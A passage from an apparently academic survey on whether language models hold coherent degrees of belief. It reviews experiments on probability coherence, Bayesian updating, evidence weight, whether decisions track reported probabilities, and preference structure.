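In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, both in separate conversations and in a single conversation. They used ten scenarios for each of three rules: two descriptions of one event get the same probability, the probabilities of exhaustive alternatives add up to 1, and an event is never more likely than something it implies. One question for the third rule was whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site, which cannot be more likely than a score of at least 90%. In separate conversations, almost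 every combination of model and rule produced Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios. In a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

Filbry and colleagues infer that the conversations don't share anything like a persistent representation. This fits the view that each instance forms its own credences. But coherence within a conversation is weaker evidence of a stable credence than it seems, because the model can see its earlier answers. Once it has written that the bridge is 70% likely to be old, it can subtract to get 30% for the negation, even if it would have given a different number had we asked about the negation first.

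Newer models can be coherent across conversations too, at least when the prompt supplies the evidence. *Latent Coherence* (Potash 2026) tested seven current models on the law of total probability. Suppose a guidebook says a bridge is old, and the guidebook's past record suggests a 60% chance that its author is careful. If the bridge is 90% likely to be old given a careful author and 50% likely given a careless one, the overall probability that it is old is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74%. A model that gives those three figures but puts the overall probability at 80% when asked directly is incoherent. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation containing the same records. On average, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5.

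These models' coherence does not seem to come only from each run working out the correct answer. Many of the records used words such as "usually" in place of numbers, and GPT-6.1 Sol's runs agreed with each other much better than with the truth. Its direct answers were about four times as far from the true probabilities as from its own calculated ones. This is good evidence that the weights, given the same records, produce a stable set of judgments, whether those judgments belong to one believer or to many similar ones.

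Other models did worse, for different reasons. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate random variation from persistent incoherence. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's stayed away from zero on particular items. An interpreter could treat GLM's answers as noisy reports of coherent credences. It is harder to treat Gemini's answers this way because averaging over more wordings would not remove the conflict. The largest gaps appeared when a claim combined several smaller claims and the evidence was verbal. In those cases, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was about as large as the difference between 40% and 60%.

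Potash's results and the forecasting results differ partly because they come from different models, but probably also because the questions differ. Answers based only on a short set of records have little room to vary from run to run, while a forecast of a film's reviews also depends on which considerations the model uses in that run.

### Methods that err in opposite directions

How we read a probability from a model also affects whether the model looks coherent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) studied Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They used 160 items, each with exactly one correct label out of three. For example, one sentence might imply another, contradict it or do neither. In separate requests, they asked whether each label applied and whether it did not. For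 Qwen, they used both the probability that the first token was "yes" and a probability that the model wrote out.

| | Jev's own probabilities | Qwen's first-token probabilities | Qwen's written probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the two answers' sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum of the two answers | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| "Yes" to both, out of 480 pairs | 31 | 4 | 47 |
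| "No" to both, out of 480 pairs | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Qwen's first-token probabilities were usually too low in total, while its written probabilities were slightly too high. If both methods had accurately reported the same incoherent credences, they would have erred in the same direction, so at least part of the incoherence comes from the method. The coherence of the written answers is also less informative than it seems, because 70% of them were either 0.95 or 0.05. A model that gives one of these values to a claim and the other to its negation is perfectly coherent, however unsure it might be.

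When Li and colleagues put all ten questions about an item into one request, Jev's average error stayed at 0.064, so we can't explain its incoherence by treating separate runs as separate believers. The error wasn't random either, since it was about five times what variation between identical requests would produce.

### Learning from evidence

Bayes' theorem says how credences should respond to evidence, which is why the photograph multiplied Ana's odds that the bridge was old by four. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, devised a score for this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For two rival claims c₁ and c₂ and a piece of evidence x, they compare

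- the expected update, log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)], and
- the observed update, log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)].

The score is the correlation between the two over many cases. In one case, c₁ was that the speaker's favourite author is Shakespeare, c₂ was that it is Jane Austen, and x was that the speaker prefers social observers. Scores in the main comparison ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models generally scored higher.

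A model that always updated half as much as it should would still have a perfect correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not show that updates are the right size. All the models updated too little. The largest Qwen model's updates rose only 0.48 times as fast as Bayes' theorem requires. At that rate, evidence that should change odds of 1 to 2 into 2 to 1 would only bring them to about even.

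Imran and colleagues used separate instances to measure the credences before the evidence, the credences after it and the likelihoods. Their score therefore describes how the weights respond to different texts, not how any one instance revised its credences. They tested only base models and used the probabilities of strings of text as credences.

Filbry and colleagues instead gave models evidence and asked for updated probabilities in the same conversation. One task was to classify invented proteins from the results of experiments, and the prompt stated the starting probabilities and how likely each result was. Models that answered without reasoning soon diverged from the correct probabilities. Reasoning models stayed close to them, and when the calculation was too hard to do exactly, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a program that approximated the answer well. But because the prompt supplied the starting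 probabilities, the result need not be the model's own credence, just as a student's answer to an exam problem need not be the student's own credence.

The game of Twenty Questions is a better test of the model's own judgments. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave for which animal was hidden with the probabilities implied by its estimates of how likely each answer was for each animal. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

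In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the principle, from the argument about dilation, that your current credence should match the credence you expect to have later. A sequence of probabilities that obeys this principle is called a martingale. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. If writing "yes" would raise this to 0.8 and writing "no" would lower it to 0.3, the expected next value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which matches the current value. If the new values would instead be 0.9 and 0.5, the expected value is 0.74, so the model should have started higher.

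Kim and colleagues had small models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one context, so each answer could affect the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. A single instance can thus become more coherent as its answers accumulate in the context, without new information about the question.

### How well a belief fits with others

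A model may be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) defines a belief's stability by considering each of the other claims the model does not reject and supposing it true. The stability is the share of these claims that would leave the model's confidence in the belief above a threshold. If the belief stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 claims, its stability is 0.88.

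Dies and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of 12 open models to estimate the probabilities of single statements and of conditionals such as "Given x, P". At most 0.21% of the pairs they checked were exactly coherent under their version of the probability rules. But the typical adjustment needed for coherence was small, about 1.5 percentage points for statements about cities, 5.2 for medical statements and 6.2 for definitions. Some of this near-coherence may come from the classifiers, which were trained on labelled statements. Dies and colleagues caution that the estimates are not direct observations of a unique hidden credence.

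The models read each statement separately, so these figures describe a pattern across runs. Dies and colleagues also tested whether stability matters within a single conversation. They paired beliefs of similar probability but different stability and had a user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the difference was statistically clear in only 11. Stability may therefore help an interpreter predict how an instance will respond to pressure, but the effect is modest.

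### Which models ought to be coherent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms of rationality such as coherence do not apply to base models, just as they do not apply to a toaster. A belief is defective if it is false, but an imagining is not. Pretraining selects a network's internal states for predicting text, so a state that predicts text well serves its purpose even if it is false. Since the text contains contradictions, we should not expect a good model of it to be coherent.

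Dragonevskiy gives an example in which half the training text comes from an author who says the bridge is old, and half from one who denies it. The first writes formally 60% of the time, and the second writes casually 60% of the time. A perfect text predictor will then give "old" a probability of 0.6 after a formal question and 0.4 after a casual one, because style is evidence about who is writing. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about the bridge. A bookmaker could ask casually and buy a ticket from the model for 40 cents that pays a dollar if the bridge is old, then ask formally and sell it back for 60 cents. More text of the same kind would not remove the inconsistency, since the model already predicts that text perfectly.

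Hofweber and colleagues think that when developers fine-tune a model by rewarding truthful answers, they select internal states for being true, so these states can count as beliefs. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so a norm of logical consistency applies too. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on a proof by James Joyce that does not involve bets. It measures the error of credences by their squared distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Our model's answers of 0.70 and 0.45 have an error of 0.3² + 0.45² = 0.2925 if the bridge is old and 0.7² + 0.55² = 0.7925 if it is not. Credences of 0.625 and 0.375 have errors of about 0.281 and 0.781, so they are more accurate in both cases. For any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are closer to the truth whatever the facts are, so a system that aims at truth should have coherent ones.

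This argument suits a chatbot that doesn't care about money better than the Dutch book argument does. But it applies only if training gave the model's states the aim of truth, and Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. A model fine-tuned after ordinary pretraining is also subject to two conflicting standards. When it contradicts itself, we cannot tell from its answers alone whether it is being irrational or correctly reproducing contradictory text.

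Hofweber and colleagues do not think norms of updating apply to current models, because they see no clear sense in which a model without something like perception has evidence. This seems too strict for an agent that searches an archive and reads what it finds. An interpretationist would also put less weight on what training selected for. If treating a base model as a rational believer predicted its behaviour well, that would be reason enough to ascribe beliefs to it, whatever it was trained to do.

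### Does incoherence rule out degrees of belief?

People also give incoherent probabilities. Psychologists find that when people judge three or more exhaustive possibilities separately, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1, while their probabilities for two opposite possibilities add up to about 1. Jev's answers follow the same pattern, with totals averaging 1.14 for three labels and 1.05 for a label and its negation. We don't conclude that people have no degrees of confidence, so incoherence alone can't show that models have none. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that aren't fully consistent as probabilities.

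However, the comparison only removes an objection. We have plenty of other evidence that people are more confident of some things than others, such as what they risk and what surprises them. A model's answers need similar support from its decisions.

How much incoherence matters also depends on its size. A discrepancy of one or two points, like GPT-6.1 Sol's, hardly affects the claim that a model is about 70% confident, though it casts doubt on a claim that its credence is exactly 0.70. Qwen's first-token probabilities were much less coherent. For the label "entailment" (one sentence implies another), they averaged 0.11 for the statement that the label applied and 0.42 for the statement that it did not. To make those averages add up to 1, we would have to change at least one of them by at least 23.5 points. An interpreter might still say that the model considers the label unlikely, but could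 hardly say how unlikely.

Representationalists can accept these conflicting probabilities as real credences if they find internal states with those strengths. Interpretationists can tolerate some irrationality if the overall pattern still predicts behaviour, but when related answers conflict this badly, they can often justify only a wide range of credences or the claim that the model is more confident in one thing than another.

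### Does training reveal credences or create them?

Developers can train models to be more coherent. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned models to immediately give the probabilities they would otherwise reach after answering repeatedly. Kim and colleagues describe a model as having a coherent "true" belief state that it cannot access immediately. On this view, the training reveals a credence the model already had.

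Their own results give some reason for doubt. On a test of common sense, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% of the time when they derived its answer from a long sequence of repeated answers. When the prompt began with five answers that the model had given independently, accuracy returned to 78%. The resulting credence therefore depends on how the sequence begins, and it is hard to see why the credence from a sequence without those initial answers should be the true one.

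Dragonevskiy's experiments raise a similar doubt. He trained a small Qwen model to answer factual questions while penalising it for any profit that a bookmaker could guarantee. Incoherence between claims and their negations almost disappeared, but in two of the four runs the model's credences stopped tracking the truth. He found that this could happen in two ways. Either every credence moved to 0.5, or the credences became extreme and consistent with each other but unrelated to the facts. All four runs started from the same model, so if the training had simply uncovered its credences, they should have ended with roughly the same ones. Adding a penalty for inaccuracy prevented these failures in eight of ten further runs, but that penalty used the correct answers, so it also taught the model what to believe.

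Betz and Richardson's networks are a more promising case, because they trained on consequences of what they already strongly believed. A person who works out what her beliefs imply may likewise form a new credence, though her old beliefs largely determine what it is. To test how far a model's existing state determines the result, researchers could train several copies separately, without giving them the correct answers, and compare their credences with each other and with the original model's choices. If every copy settled near 0.62 for the bridge and the original had bet accordingly, the training would probably have revealed a credence the original already had. If one copy settled at 0.55 and another at 0.70, the training would have created a precise credence where the original had at most a range.

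## Do models act on the degrees of belief they report?

A model could report coherent probabilities and never use them in its decisions. Suppose it reports an 80% probability that a bridge is old, but makes every decision about the bridge as if the probability were 50%. An interpretationist would put its credence nearer to 50% than to 80%. The most direct way to test whether a model has the credences it reports is therefore to collect its probabilities and decisions about the same cases and check whether the decisions match the probabilities.

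### Two conditions on a reported belief

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Khurram Yamin and colleagues set out two conditions that a reported probability should meet if it is the belief behind a model's decisions.

The first is that the report should contain everything the model knows about the outcome that affects its decisions. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease in only 50 of them. If 30% were all the model had to go on, the disease should be about equally common in both halves. If 20 of the 50 diagnosed patients turn out to have it, against 10 of the other 50, the diagnoses contain information that the reports left out. In symbols, the condition is

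a ⊥ θ | p

where a is the action, θ is the true outcome and p is the reported probability. It means that once we know p, learning a tells us nothing more about θ.

The second condition is that choices should move steadily with the report. If the only options are to diagnose a disease or rule it out, the model should never become less likely to diagnose as its reported probability rises. A third option, such as deferring the decision, complicates this, because the options compete with each other. For each action, let dₐ be the utility of taking it if the patient is ill minus the utility of taking it if the patient is healthy. Let qₐ(p) be how often the model takes that action when it reports p. Then the sum

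Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ

should never fall as p rises. For example, let d be 1 for diagnosing, 0.5 for deferring and 0 for ruling the disease out. If the model diagnoses 10% of patients and defers on 30% when it reports 20%, the sum is 0.25. If it diagnoses 50% and defers on 30% when it reports 60%, the sum is 0.65, so the model passes.

Neither condition assumes a particular utility function. Details about a patient can change the expected utility of an action only by changing the model's belief, so the first condition should hold for any utilities. For the second, a program searches for values of d that make the sum rise, and the model fails only if there are none. Assigning a very low utility to false alarms would make the model diagnose less often, but wouldn't violate either condition. Both conditions also allow for some randomness. For instance, they hold for an agent that chooses actions using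 the softmax formula with expected utilities in place of logits.

The researchers assume that utilities depend only on the action and the outcome, not on other details of the case. Without this assumption, we could explain any pattern of diagnoses by saying that the model wanted to diagnose exactly those patients, much as we could explain why Dennett's lectern stays where it is by saying that it wants to.

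They also prove a converse, that if a model's choices meet both conditions, some nearly rational agent who really held the reported beliefs would behave in the same way. Meeting the conditions doesn't prove that the model holds those beliefs, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet them too. But failing either one shows that the model isn't a nearly rational agent with those beliefs.

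### The medical results

The researchers tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning. They used 200 cases from each of four medical settings: structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in infants. The models gave probabilities and made decisions in separate conversations.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first condition. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted who was ill from the reported probabilities alone, then from the probabilities and decisions together. Adding the decisions reduced the squared error by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama. The reduction also varied by setting. For heart disease it was 10% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1, while for fever it averaged 2%.

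The models did better on the second condition. In nine combinations, choices clearly moved in the right direction at every step. Six more were compatible with choices that sometimes stayed level but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama's decisions about fever clearly broke the condition.

The failures of the first condition show that a single report doesn't fully capture the belief behind a decision, but they don't rule out such a belief. When the researchers asked for the same probability several times, the answers had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 for half its patients and 0.4 for the other half, but noise leads it to say 50% for all of them. If it diagnoses only the first half, its decisions will reveal a difference in credence that its reports hide, even though every decision follows from an exact credence. The remedy is to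 treat both reports and decisions as imperfect evidence of a belief that we can't observe directly.

### One number behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder took this approach. They assumed that a single latent variable, z, between 0 and 1, underlies all of a model's responses to a case and represents the model's degree of belief. They then inferred z from some of the responses and tested how well it predicted the others.

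Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked for a probability: one as a number, one as a choice of five labels from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one as a choice of five ranges. A fourth asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. The other twelve asked for decisions under explicit instructions, using three framings for each of four probability thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%). For the 20% threshold, one framing told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one point if not. In the third, missing the disease was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. All three favour acting if the probability is above 20%.

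For each yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z)

where logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds, z / (1 − z), and βⱼ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The slope βⱼ sets how sharply the choice depends on the belief, and αⱼ and βⱼ together set the threshold at which yes and no are equally likely. With a slope of 2 and a threshold of 0.2, for example, the model says yes 17% of the time when z is 0.1, 50% of the time when z is 0.2, and 94% of the time when z is 0.5. For the numerical reports, Smolin and Wilder assumed that the average report equals z.

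They collected responses from nine models to 500 cases in each of the three domains (kidney disease, the game Werewolf and survey experiments), and kept a fifth of the cases for testing. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the probability answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where chance is 50%, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

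In these tests, Smolin and Wilder had already seen how the model answered each kind of question in other cases. They also ran a harder test, in which all the instructed decisions had to share one α and one β:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 0.2. They fitted this formula to two of the three framings and predicted the third, did the same with the three domains, and then held out a framing and a domain together. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked nearly all pairs correctly and explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

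This is the best evidence so far that interpreting strong models as believers helps predict their behavior, as Dennett said it should. An observer who had seen a model follow thresholds and take bets in Werewolf and social science could predict how it would weigh missed diagnoses against unnecessary tests.

The results also support asking models for their probabilities. In the best models, the numerical report alone achieved more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other responses combined. Once Smolin and Wilder took the inferred belief into account, the decisions of highly capable models added little information about the true outcome. This fits the idea that noise in single reports caused some of the failures in the medical tests, although the models and measures were different.

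### An order or an exact value?

Predicting the ranking of cases well doesn't require exact credences, since squaring every z would leave the ranking unchanged. Explained variance depends on more than order, but it can be high even when individual predictions are far off. If a model's reports vary across cases with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, explaining 80% of the variance still leaves a typical error of about 13 points, which is close to the 15-point gap between the two answers about the bridge.

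The decisions don't fix the scale either, because each has its own slope and threshold in the main analysis. If we square the odds for every belief and threshold, so that a belief of 0.6 becomes 0.69 and a threshold of 0.2 becomes 0.06, and also halve every slope, the formula predicts exactly the same decisions. Only the probability reports can distinguish the two versions. So the decisions support an ordering of the cases and give some information about the distances between them, but the numbers come from the model's reports. If a model always reported exaggerated confidence, the inferred beliefs would be exaggerated too, and the fitted thresholds would shift to compensate.

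The instructed thresholds provide a better check. The meaning of an instruction to act at 20% doesn't depend on the model's reports, so we can see whether a model starts to act when its inferred belief, on the scale of its reports, reaches 0.2. Smolin and Wilder show results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to the instructed thresholds. The weaker models' thresholds depended on the framing, and models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

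Strong models' decisions therefore give some support to the numbers they report, as well as to the order. But none of the instructed thresholds was above one-third, so a model with a credence of 0.65 in a claim and one with a credence of 0.8 should both say yes to all twelve instructed questions. Even with some randomness, their choices would hardly differ. With a slope of 3 and a threshold of one-third, the first would say yes about 98% of the time and the second 99.8%. These decisions could show that a model thinks the bridge is probably old, but not whether its credence is 0.65 or 0.8. To tell those apart, we would need thresholds between them.

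The prompts also asked the models to reason before answering. A strong model could write down an estimate of the probability and then apply the instructions to it. The model would still be acting on a stated probability, but the state behind its decision might be closer to what Dennett calls an opinion than to a credence that existed before the model wrote anything.

### How much uncertainty remains in one case?

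For each case, Smolin and Wilder's method gives a probability distribution over possible values of z, not a single value. We can roughly estimate how wide it might be from the spread of repeated reports in the medical study. If each report equals the credence plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% interval around a single report extends about 0.2 on either side. Averaging three reports would reduce this to about 0.11. An average report of 0.72 would then be compatible with any credence from 0.61 to 0.83, a range that includes both answers about the bridge.

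Asking more questions would narrow the interval, to about 0.02 on either side with 100 reports. But that interval would be for an average over many runs, and the branching experiment suggests that the average may not be close to any single run's credence.

Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second latent variable and replacing the simple formula with curved relationships. Neither change noticeably improved their predictions for any of the nine models in any domain. This is some evidence against imprecise credences. If a model's credences were ranges of varying width and it bet cautiously, its bets would follow the bottom of each range, while its reports might follow the middle. A second variable for the width could then have improved the predictions.

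However, the questions weren't designed to detect ranges. The model had to say yes or no to every decision and couldn't name separate buying and selling prices the way Ana did. If the range were equally wide in every case, the fitted thresholds would also hide it. One variable is enough to predict these 16 responses, but it may not be enough to predict how a model would respond to new evidence, which Smolin and Wilder didn't test.

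### Equal probabilities, different evidence

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They distinguish a belief's content, the probability it gives now, from its weight, the number of new observations it is worth. Someone who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and then sees k heads in n tosses, should give the next toss a probability of heads of (k + 1) / (n + 2). Two such beliefs can have the same content but different weights, as with Ana's tested and untested coins.

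To measure weight, Li and colleagues gave a model evidence in which a proportion π of the tosses were heads, and then added m new tosses with a proportion κ of heads. By varying both proportions, they estimated how much each affected the model's new answer:

p = c + a × π + S × κ, and w = m × a / S

If the old proportion has twice the influence of the new one after 16 new tosses, the old evidence has a weight of 32 tosses. An ideal observer always gives 64 old tosses a weight of 64.

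A model's estimates shouldn't depend on whether it sees a list of all 64 tosses or a summary that gives the number of heads and tails. To test this, the researchers chose lists and summaries that led a model to give nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the list. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the list moved 2.5 times as far. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike, and only when asked how likely the next toss was to be heads. When asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, it gave the summary about five times the weight of the list.

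The table shows what 64 tosses were worth in four of the nine open models, when the models answered without reasoning first.

| Model | List, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

These differences noticeably affect the updated probability. Suppose 32 of the 64 tosses in the summary are heads, and 12 of the next 16 are heads. An ideal observer's probability would rise from 0.50 to 0.55. If the summary counted as only 9 tosses, the probability would rise to 0.65, and if it counted as 151, to 0.52.

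As Ana's two coins showed, credences can be exact even when the same probability has different weights behind it. It is a harder problem that the models gave the same evidence different weights depending on its format and on the question. Adding a second number for weight can't solve this, because without reasoning these models often have no single weight. In some small models, even the probability depended on how the researchers measured it. After a list of 64 tosses, Llama 3.1 8B's token probabilities for the next outcome followed the proportion of heads fairly closely (slope 0.74), but its stated estimate hardly followed it at all (slope 0.02).

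Li and colleagues propose that the models work out an answer each time from whatever text they can see, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. In one test, the researchers altered the activations of two small models so that the models predicted as if they had seen a different list of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 24% of the change remained, compared with more than 40% of the difference between real lists. Qwen3.8-27B kept more of the change, so the explanation may not hold for every kind of network.

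Reasoning mostly removed the problem. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and they then gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either format. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both lists and summaries a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave summaries only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of lists. An interpreter can therefore ascribe a much more definite belief about a coin to a model that reasons. But the models that wrote down counts answered from the written total even when they had miscounted. This method also doesn't carry over to a claim about a bridge, where there is no number of observations to write down.

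### Decisions that ignore the stakes

Some studies find a much weaker link between confidence and action. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, let models answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model with confidence c should answer only if

c ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On a very difficult academic test with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini's average stated confidence was 67%, and its choices matched this rule only 26% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

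An interpretationist could try to explain this by the models' utilities instead of their beliefs. If GPT-5 mini is 67% sure and the penalty is 100, answering has an expected score of 0.67 − 33, or about −32. Answering would be rational only if the act itself were worth more than 32 points to the model. More likely, the points meant little to it, just as ten dollars may mean little to a chatbot. In that case we can infer almost nothing about its beliefs from its choices.

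Wang and colleagues' results may differ from Smolin and Wilder's partly because the studies tested different kinds of decision. Smolin and Wilder asked models to make recommendations about patients, players and experiments, whereas Wang and colleagues asked them to decide whether to answer a question, and training gives models a strong tendency to answer. Most of the models Wang and colleagues tested were also small or inexpensive versions. Still, their results show that a model can report a stable probability without acting on it, so good performance in one kind of decision doesn't guarantee good performance in another.

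A model's confidence can also affect its decisions by the wrong amount. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B abstained more often as its confidence fell. But when instructions set a threshold, a one-point rise in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold. Either the model's beliefs or its preferences could explain such a shortfall, and *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) combines reported beliefs with estimated utilities to separate the two.

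### Training models to decide coherently

Developers can train models to act on their reported beliefs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) used six open models of 2 to 12 billion parameters and 200 cases from fields such as finance, medicine and education. They first gave each model only the evidence, asked it for a probability five times, and took the average as its belief. In new conversations, they gave it the same evidence with a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and an action. In one case, the model had to decide whether to offer academic support to a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out was at least 100 / 1,100, or about 9%.

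Before training, when the models answered without reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same response. Their probabilities also changed when the stakes appeared, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than sampling noise would explain. In decision theory, the stakes can change what an agent should do but not how likely it should think an event is. If a model's probability changes with the stakes, an interpreter can't use the belief measured in one decision to predict another.

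Yamin and colleagues trained the models to keep their original average probability and choose the action with the lowest expected cost, but did not train them on the true outcomes. After training with written reasoning, the three best models chose the wrong action given their stated probability less than 2% of the time in familiar framings. Training without written reasoning reduced the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points.

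Most of what the models learned about choosing actions carried over to new subjects, but less did to new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole class of framings, such as bets and trades, models trained to answer directly still chose wrongly in those framings 16% to 43% of the time. Three of the models trained to reason did worse there than they had with ordinary reasoning prompts before training. An interpreter could therefore predict a trained model's decisions well in some settings, but shouldn't assume that the model has learned to apply its beliefs everywhere.

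The training also does not show that the models had exact credences to begin with. Like training for coherent probabilities, it may create a credence instead of revealing one. If a model's five answers about the bridge ranged from 65% to 80% and averaged 72%, the researchers would train it to say 72% and act accordingly. Using the median instead might have produced a different credence.

The researchers also trained models to notice when a prompt left out one of the costs. Untrained models that answered directly correctly said which cost was missing, or that none was, in only 11% to 43% of cases, and direct training raised this to at least 85%. When a cost was missing, the trained models gave a probability but declined to choose an action. This is sensible for an assistant that should apply its user's priorities. But a person who cared about the student could often decide without being told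 how bad dropping out would be, because she would have her own view.

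## Do models have preferences of definite strength?

An assistant that waits to be told how much each outcome matters may have no view of its own, or it may have one and set it aside. To find out, researchers ask models to choose between outcomes without telling them what to value. If the choices follow a stable pattern, an interpreter can try to work out how strongly the model prefers one outcome to another.

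### The Utility Engineering study

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The 500 descriptions make 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked the most informative ones. The researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

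They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ, with a variance σ², and that the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the square root is 1, and the language model picks the better outcome 84% of the time. If each variance is 2, the figure falls to 69%. A narrow majority can therefore come from a small difference in utility or from a lot of noise, and it takes many overlapping comparisons to tell which.

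Preferences form a cycle if a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice are cycles. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of triples for the largest models. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, produced fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities described their choices better. This is good evidence that the larger models have a rough order of preference, but weaker evidence that the order is complete. Three outcomes from such a varied list will often differ greatly in appeal, so a model with firm preferences only about large differences would rarely produce a cycle.

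A model's choices can also fit a ranking only weakly. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies two standards to choices among seven moral principles. The weaker standard requires a single ranking to predict which principle the model chooses more often in every pair. The stricter one requires the model to choose in line with that ranking at least 90% of the time. A model that chose the higher-ranked principle in 55% of its answers for every pair would meet only the weaker standard.

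Ranking outcomes doesn't determine how strong the preferences between them are, and the estimated strengths depend partly on the assumption about noise. A 99% preference is 2.3 times as strong as an 84% preference under the Thurstonian model with equal variances, but 2.8 times as strong under the Bradley–Terry model, a popular alternative that uses the same curve as the softmax formula.

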